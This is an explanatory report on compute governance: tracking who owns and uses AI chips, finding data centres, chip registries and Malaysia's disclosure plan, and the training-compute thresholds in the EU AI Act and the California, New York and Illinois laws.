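# Compute governance: seeing who can build advanced AI, steering who gets computing power, and enforcing rules on its use

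## What compute governance is and the three capacities it offers

Compute governance is the use of computing power, and the hardware that supplies it, as a tool of AI policy. "Compute" means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Governments already use compute this way. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the US, Britain and the European Union all fund public computing centres, partly so that university researchers can do work that would otherwise need a large company's budget.

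*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) sorts compute governance measures by what they let a government do. A government can track compute to learn who is developing AI, subsidise or limit access to compute to favour some projects over others, and use its control over compute to make developers follow rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), published a month earlier, set out this scheme in detail and named the three capacities visibility, allocation and enforcement.

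### From chips to a model

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute, along with people who have the skills to combine them. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, an algorithm runs many examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Inference means running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in a training run, but a popular model gives so many answers that inference uses more compute overall. Sastry and colleagues cite Nvidia and Amazon estimates from around 2021 that put inference at 80 to 90 percent of the total.

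A single chip would take too long to train a leading model, so developers link thousands of AI chips into a cluster, with networking fast enough for the chips to work on one job together. Few developers own a cluster of that size. Most rent from a cloud provider, a company that owns data centres and rents out its chips over a network. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this business. The firm that trains a model is often different from the firm that holds the chips, and a regulator can question either.

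Compute stands out among the inputs because using more of it has reliably produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's error on its training task falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow. The laws are less useful for predicting particular skills, which can appear suddenly. Developers have still acted on them, and the compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months from 2010, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only about every two years over the same period, and the rest of the growth came from spending on bigger clusters.

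### Units

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured by its total FLOP, and legal thresholds for AI models usually refer to this total. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to an outside estimate.

FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster works, and relates to FLOP as speed does to distance. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at 990 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10^15. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so Sastry and colleagues assume they reach 30 percent of the peak. At that rate, one H100 would need more than two thousand years to repeat GPT-4's training. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a size Amazon announced in 2023, would need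 about 39 days.

Analysts compare stocks of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. US export controls instead use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Chips process shorter numbers faster, and multiplying by bit length adjusts for this. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about the same for both.

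### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties set compute apart from the other inputs.

Large-scale AI computing is *detectable* because, unlike an algorithm, it has a physical footprint. Amazon's 20,000-chip cluster would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and data centres of this kind occupy buildings the size of several football fields and need permits and large power connections.

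Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip busy with one customer's job is also unavailable for another's. But once someone publishes data or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

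Compute is *quantifiable* because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may track or direct people.

The supply chain for AI chips is concentrated, with only one or a few suppliers at several steps, so a government needs to monitor or intervene at only a few points.

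Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and rate no other input "high" on any of them. These ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, but the claim that the supply chain is concentrated is easy to check.

An AI chip starts with a designer, usually Nvidia, which had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips when the 2024 paper appeared. The designer sends its plans to a contract manufacturer, nearly always the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) for the most advanced AI chips. In 2020 TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. More companies have since begun designing AI chips. Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, reported in 2025 that Microsoft and Meta were developing their own, as Amazon already did, and Amazon was by then one of TSMC's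 ten largest customers. Having more designers does not ease the manufacturing bottleneck if they use the same factories.

TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Printing the smallest features requires extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that exchange data with it very quickly. Three companies dominate the supply. SK Hynix had 50 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported that the Chinese company CXMT was about to begin limited production in October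 2026, although only 20 to 30 percent of its chips were usable. In November, no Chinese manufacturer could yet make the memory in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

A last step, advanced packaging, joins processor and memory into one unit. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90 percent of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and this kind of packaging in 2025, by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production. Most of the rest went into other products. A regulator counting AI chips at the source would therefore probably do better to count memory stacks or packaging orders than silicon wafers.

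Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. They intend compute governance to apply only to these chips, not to phones, laptops or games consoles.

### Why not simply regulate use

Most product regulation deals with harmful uses. Sastry and colleagues expect any AI regime to include rules on use, but think them insufficient for the gravest risks. A trained model runs on comparatively little hardware, so once developers publish its weights or thieves steal them, nobody can find every copy. Some harms, such as a new pathogen designed by a model, can follow from a single use and spread far beyond the place of use. A model could also do damage even if its developer runs it only inside the company. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes a large cluster for weeks or months, which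 gives a regulator something to notice and time to act.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Visibility, as Sastry and colleagues define it, is the ability to understand how actors develop, use and deploy AI, and which of them matter most at the frontier. They sketch four mechanisms for it:

- estimates of what a company or country can build, from public information about its compute;
- a duty on cloud providers and AI developers to report large training runs;
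- an international registry that records each transfer of an advanced AI chip;
- monitoring of workloads, the jobs that chips are running, by methods that keep the customer's data private.

Allocation is the ability to influence the course of AI development by changing who has AI capabilities and for which projects. The mechanisms here differ a great deal in ambition:

- extra compute for beneficial work, such as defences against cyberattack or research in public health;
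- redistribution of compute across and within countries, for instance towards poorer states or universities;
- changes to the overall pace of AI progress, perhaps through a government reserve that buys up new chips and releases them gradually;
- a joint international project with its own cluster, on the model of the physics laboratory CERN.

Enforcement is the ability to prevent or respond to breaches of laws and norms on AI, whether the breach is a reckless training run or a deliberately malicious use. Fines and prosecutions remain available, and compute adds some technical means:

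- physical limits on how many chips can link up at high speed, which would cap the size of a cluster;
- remote enforcement, in which a chip slows down or stops when its digital licence expires;
- multiparty control, in which a very large training run can start only after several parties have signed for it cryptographically;
- conditions that cloud providers apply on a regulator's behalf, such as an audit before a customer may rent compute on a large scale.

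Sastry and colleagues knew of no standard classification, so they arrived at this one by trial and error while sorting policy ideas into groups. They say their emphasis on visibility and enforcement draws partly on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities avoid ruining shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems. The arrangements that lasted tended to include monitoring and penalties. They also say that allocation draws on differential technological development, the principle that society can lower the risks of new technology by influencing the order in which inventions arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangers they protect against.

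The capacities overlap and depend on each other, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a country requires developers to submit safety tests before training any model above 10^26 FLOP, and requires sellers to report large deliveries of AI chips to a regulator. In March, the regulator learns from these reports that a company called Halden has received 30,000 H100s at one site, enough to pass 10^26 FLOP in about 130 days at 30 percent of peak speed. Halden has submitted no tests and does not reply when the regulator asks what the cluster is for. But it has another 40,000 chips on order, and the regulator tells the seller to withhold them until the tests arrive. Halden could carry on with the chips it has, but its competitors are expanding, so it submits the tests in June.

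Without the delivery reports, the regulator would not have known there was anyone to ask. If it had had no authority over deliveries, it would have had to go to court, which takes longer than 130 days in most countries. The regulator still needs the reports after blocking the order because Halden may try to buy through a reseller. The reports establish only what the cluster could do, and it is harder to find out whether Halden was actually training a large model.

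Sastry and colleagues do not recommend any of the twelve mechanisms. They disagree about which, if any, would be desirable, and each of the nineteen signed on the understanding that authorship did not mean agreement with every claim. They call enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and offer its mechanisms as directions for research. Several of the nineteen worked at OpenAI, which would be subject to such rules. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary for a wider audience, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that readers may suspect a bias towards AI developers, and call that suspicion healthy.

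### The comparison with uranium

Advocates often compare compute with uranium. Uranium ore is processed into yellowcake and then enriched to make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. Similarly, raw materials are made into chips, which developers use to train models that may be harmless or dangerous. Both processes are long and expensive and rely on large facilities that outsiders can watch. States have tracked and controlled nuclear material for decades with serial numbers, export controls and international inspections, and Sastry and colleagues partly credit these measures for the small number of nuclear-armed states. Compute looks easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59.

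The analogy between chips and uranium fails in several ways. A chip is more like a centrifuge, since it does the processing. Chips give off no radiation, so customs officers cannot find them with a radiation detector. Enriched uranium has a few known uses, while a capable model has many, most of them harmless. The most serious difference is that a bomb design is useless without fissile material, which is hard to get, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train.

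## Finding out who has the chips and where they are

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, and no public register records where the chips go. An outsider has to estimate total sales, divide the chips among owners, then among the developers that use them, and finally look for the buildings that house them. Epoch AI does all of this using mostly public sources. Its results show roughly how much a government could learn today without passing a new law.

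### Sales

Epoch AI estimates chip sales from Nvidia's revenue, because Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI compute and reports its revenue every quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales, analysts split Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, then divide each part by an estimated average price. The price is the weak point of this method, because Epoch AI can only put the average H100 in 2024 at $25,000 to $32,000, so $10 billion of H100 revenue could mean anything from about 310,000 to 400,000 chips.

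In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, not counting China. The estimates from Epoch AI's model were 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8 percent too high for the older chips and 15 percent too low for the newer ones.

Other designers' chips take more guesswork. Google buys its own chips, called TPUs, through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates the spending from Broadcom's statements and the price from what a TPU costs to make. For Amazon it relies mainly on one company disclosure, and for Huawei on other analysts' counts. Most figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* come with a range that has a 90 percent chance of containing the true number, and the top of the range is typically about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and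 least confident about Amazon. It does not subtract chips that owners have retired, but sales have grown so fast that this should matter little.

The total comes to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

### Owners

Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one buys. Epoch AI takes each customer's share from analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, then compares it with the customer's own spending. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership gives the example of Meta, which accounted for about 11 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024, according to the analysts. Using the same share for 2025 would have implied that Nvidia chips were a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending, even though AI was probably driving that spending up, so Epoch AI raised its estimate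 to about 13 percent.

Some owners' chip holdings are easier to estimate. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, publishes its power capacity and has published chip counts. Nvidia designed several weaker chips to comply with US export rules on China, and Epoch AI attributes all of those to Chinese customers.

Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had computing power equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent. That figure excludes smuggled chips and might more than double if they were included.

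A regulator could therefore reach most of the world's AI compute by dealing with five American companies. The rest is much harder to reach, since about a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to owners outside Epoch AI's main list. These include dozens of small cloud companies and projects that governments outside the United States have promoted, and Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown. Sales dates also show only roughly when chips come into use. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, and weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data centre.

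### Users

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so they would barely appear on a list of chip owners. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, and Epoch AI often has to infer the number of chips from the developers' power capacity or spending.

OpenAI is the best documented. It has disclosed that its data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts gigawatts into chips by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network, while a Blackwell chip in a GB200 server needs about 2,090 watts and does the work of two and a half H100s. The calculation gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill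 of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million.

The figure for Anthropic rests on weaker evidence, mainly a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, but Epoch AI has not determined the cause.

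Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
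| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips between their AI labs and other work, such as choosing which adverts and posts people see.

The five middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had already concluded in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that these developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Their exact share depends on how long chips take to install. If the delay is three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the five developers had 38 percent of them. If it is six months, only about 12 million were running, and the share is just over half. Either way, a regulator that watched only the leading developers would miss a great deal of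 compute, although much of it runs smaller models or systems that recommend content.

### Buildings

Most searches for a data centre begin with a tip, because satellite pictures of a whole country are expensive. Commercial pictures cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Even at the lowest price, photographing the whole United States once would cost nearly $150 million. Epoch AI starts from news reports, company announcements and other databases. For instance, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched satellite images of the county until it found a large area of cleared land. It recognised the buildings there because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

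Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Rows of cooling units with large fans usually stand on the roof or beside the walls, because AI chips produce a lot of heat. Emergency diesel generators line the building, and an electrical substation stands nearby. The generators usually require a permit because they pollute the air, and the permit may give their number and size.

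Cooling equipment can also be used to estimate how much computing goes on inside a data centre. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, measures their fans and compares them with manufacturers' specifications. One building at a Google site in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which by this method could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit listed almost exactly the same capacity. Epoch AI expects its estimates of a site's power supply for computing to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth four times out of five, but it has made larger mistakes. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside to measure, yet it can hold tens of thousands of chips.

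Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking compute because they do not show how many chips a building holds or what type they are. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the chips are not visible from satellites, but found in case studies of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee that official announcements did not always match what was on the ground. Images are therefore more useful for checking a company's claims than as a substitute for them.

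Epoch AI's *Data Centers* now covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The largest by compute is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

### The gap between owners and places

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) pointed out that Epoch AI knew much more about who owned chips than about where they were. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 78 percent, to a particular company. Of the rest, Chinese customers had 1.12 million, and smaller companies and unknown buyers had 3.36 million. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covered only 15 percent of the 20.2 million.

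The 15 percent figure dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The catalogue covered 44 percent of global AI compute by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Epoch AI put it at 46 percent on 3 December, with an interval from 30 to 79 percent. Much of the original gap was therefore due to limited searching. The catalogue probably still misses many sites outside the United States, where its coverage is thin, and many below 100 megawatts, which attract less news.

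If a company is known to own chips, a government with legal authority over it can ask where they are. Chips with no known owner or location are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that there are on the order of a million of these, and treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of any secret cluster. A cluster that large would be among the biggest in the world, so the limit is not very reassuring.

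### How small a site can be and still stand out

A government cannot rely on public announcements to find undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten asked what would reveal sites of different sizes if nobody had tried to hide them. Their figures for similar sites draw on a 2023 estimate of the world's data centres, which was probably too low even then.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Cooling equipment | Similar sites |
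|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | large outdoor plant, spread over a big site | some fraction of the data centres above 10 MW |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus supermarkets and cold stores |
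| 100 | about 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that is too large for the size of its building. The site fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has chillers that look like those on any mid-sized hotel. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container, and its air conditioners resemble those on 43 percent of US commercial buildings.

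A test by the researcher Joshua Clymer fits this pattern. Clymer built an image classifier to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites is a tiny sample, and a classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

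Electricity records are a second source of evidence, if the power company cooperates. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a data centre draws a high and nearly constant load. But so do many factories and cryptocurrency mines, and the US government has identified 137 mining sites with loads of up to 500 megawatts. A site can also stay out of the records by generating its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that someone actively hiding a site could conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger number would be difficult to hide.

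Better chips make computing power harder to find, because they do more computation with the same electricity and cooling. By Epoch AI's figures, 10 megawatts of computing equipment could run about 6,900 H100s, or 4,800 GB200 chips that together do the work of 12,100 H100s.

Small sites matter less for training than one might expect from how many there are. At 30 percent of peak speed, 1,000 H100s would take more than two years to repeat GPT-4's training, and 10,000 would take eleven weeks. Small sites become more dangerous if developers learn to train good models with less compute or to link distant sites over ordinary networks. Koopmanschap and Barten expect progress on both.

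### A registry of chips

Estimates of this kind start from totals, so they can't be used to track an individual chip from one owner to the next, as a registry could. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and six would also track production.

At the factory, the manufacturer would give each chip an identifier that is hard to remove or copy and enter it in the register. Inspectors could compare the entries with the output of the packaging lines. The designer would then report selling the chip to a server assembler, and the assembler would report selling it to a cloud company. Each buyer would confirm receipt, so that a seller could not report a sale that never happened. The final owner would record where the chip is installed and report if it is moved, breaks or is scrapped.

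Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a company has registered 20,000 chips and secretly sold 2,000 of them. An inspector picks identifiers at random and asks to see those chips. Each pick has a one-in-ten chance of landing on a missing chip, so 29 picks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 200 are missing, it takes about 300 picks. The number of picks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. The inspector has to arrive at short notice, before the company can borrow chips from another site, and reading an identifier may mean taking a server out of service. Electronic location checks might eventually replace some of the visits.

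If a chip went missing, its last registered owner would be liable unless it could document a sale, a theft or the chip's destruction. The penalty would have to exceed what a smuggler would pay for the chip. H100-generation chips sell for about $25,000 on average, so a fine of a few thousand dollars per chip would not deter owners from selling to smugglers.

Random checks on a few large fleets would cost little compared with the value of the chips. The expense would come from checking the thousands of smaller owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement costs to rise as the limit on unmonitored compute falls, because more people could then break the rules. Companies would also have to reveal holdings that they regard as trade secrets, and a list of every large cluster in the world would attract spies.

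Owners would have to declare chips sold before the registry opened, and dishonest owners might not. This problem shrinks with time. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling each year, these older chips would make up a third of total compute after one year and a ninth after two, though there would still be enough of them to fill a large secret cluster.

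Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who should run such a system. Nvidia has sales records but also a commercial reason not to look too closely at its customers. The US Commerce Department, which licenses exports of AI chips, could begin without a treaty because American companies design most of them. But other governments might not welcome American inspectors, and the department would have little control over chips that Chinese companies make for the Chinese market. An international body could in principle address both problems, but only if the United States and China agreed to let it in. The Commerce Department is the more likely starting point, with help from the countries that host the data centres.

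### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia is planning a modest version of this. In November 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported AI chips legally and then shipped them abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reported that, in response, the government would make operators declare how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells) they import, how much power they use, where their facilities are, who runs them and who their largest customers are. The duty would last for the life of a data centre. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are operating.

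Later that month Johari narrowed the plan so that Malaysian operators would have to report only GPUs under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. If the US lifted its controls on a chip, they would no longer have to report it. The government expects to bring a bill to parliament in 2027.

The ministry also admitted that it did not yet have operators' details of their customers in China. It needed them urgently because a US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that the gap was understandable, because nobody had required operators to disclose their customers before and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators may not know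 who uses their data centres. A colocation company rents space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers, and those tenants may in turn sell computing time to others. Tan recommended a secure and confidential reporting channel as the first priority.

Power readings could expose a data centre that has imported thousands of chips and uses almost no electricity, but they cannot show how many chips it has. Chips differ in their rated power, rarely run at exactly that rating, and share the building with cooling and other equipment. For example, if a site declares 10,000 H100s, those chips and their servers would draw up to 14.5 megawatts, on Epoch AI's figures. Data centres typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, so a normal reading would be between 8.7 and 11.6 megawatts. If the operator had shipped 2,000 of the chips abroad, the reading would be between 7.0 and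 9.3 megawatts, so a reading of 9 megawatts would fit either case.

Tom's Hardware concluded that reliable verification would need physical audits or some way to track individual processors. Johari did not specify whether operators would have to report chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. Without serial numbers, an inspector can count the chips in a building but cannot tell whether they are the ones the operator imported. The plan would also make operators pay for all the electricity capacity they reserve, which may help indirectly by making it more expensive to keep an empty data centre as a cover for smuggling.

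### What the chips are doing

Even a perfect registry would list only the type, owner and location of each chip. Like the delivery reports in the Halden example, it could not show whether a large training run was under way. Epoch AI estimates that the Omaha site holds 199,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Knowing the user would not show whether the chips were being used for training either. OpenAI, for example, used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for inference, according to Epoch AI.

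Who uses a data centre's chips can also change quickly, even if the chips don't move or change owner. Epoch AI noted that in 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic.

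## Deciding how much training compute should trigger rules

Even when a regulator knows where the chips are, it has to decide which uses of them matter. The European Union and three American states do this with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The threshold is a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Testing then has to establish whether those models are dangerous.

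Training compute is a suitable trigger for rules because developers know roughly how much they will use before the model exists. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, a developer has only a vague idea of the amount three to twelve months before training, while it is planning the data centre. It has a reliable estimate in the last two weeks, once it has committed the chips.

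Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable in general. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared 231 language models and found that those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting text. Epoch AI tested the link by estimating models' training compute from their benchmark scores. The estimates differed from the known amounts by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is usually accurate enough to tell a model trained with 10^25 FLOP from one trained with 10^26. But Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the relationship may be different for them.

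### Calculating the size of a training run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters (another word for weights) on 30 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text. For each token the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The total is therefore six operations per parameter per token:

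6 × 200 billion × 30 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The same run can be measured from the hardware. Suppose it occupies 20,000 H100s for 60 days, or 5.18 million seconds, and the chips average 35 percent of their peak speed:

20,000 × 990 trillion × 0.35 × 5.18 million = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The first formula leaves out some operations that depend on the length of the text, but this rarely matters. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula includes only those. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because developers guard their chip records less closely than their model designs. The two methods usually give results within a factor of two of each other, so a regulator can ask for both and look into any large discrepancy.

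Deciding which computing belongs in the total is harder. Erben and colleagues would leave out failed experiments, since these do not change the final model's weights. They would also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic training data, because the data can be reused for other models. A recital in the EU's AI Act, however, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. If a developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, though they admit that this could let a developer hide compute.

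### The laws that use thresholds

The example run is 3.6 times over the EU's threshold and just over a third of the way to the American ones.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties apply since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
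| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar to California's, but incident reports within 72 hours and registration for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
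| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits of large developers | Separate maximums for first and later violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

None of these laws forbids a training run because of its size or makes a developer wait for approval of one.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but its developer may argue that it does not. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable. Developers can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

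The state laws add a test of company size. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any developer above 10^26 operations must publish basic information about its models and report incidents. Only developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fines apply only to these large developers, so a smaller company that ignores its duties would face no civil penalty under the act itself. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two tiers and exempts universities' academic research.

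New York's law was originally stricter. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones before the legislature cut them. Illinois enacted its own law in July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard, because leading developers sell their models in all three states.

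The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report training runs above that size to the federal government, and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the order proved such reporting workable, but it lasted only fifteen months, and nobody tested it against a developer determined to evade it. The current laws also rely on developers' own figures.

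### How many models are over each line

Epoch AI has identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and 22 more that might have. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025. Only two have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26. Another eight have no numerical estimate, so some may also be above 10^26.

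Later totals are forecasts or rough impressions. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a note on the 2026 Illinois act by the law firm Crowell & Moring, still put the number at "a handful". For the European threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. The true count in December 2026 is probably well above 33 for the European threshold and between a handful and a few dozen for the American one. Outsiders can't be more exact because few leading developers publish their training compute.

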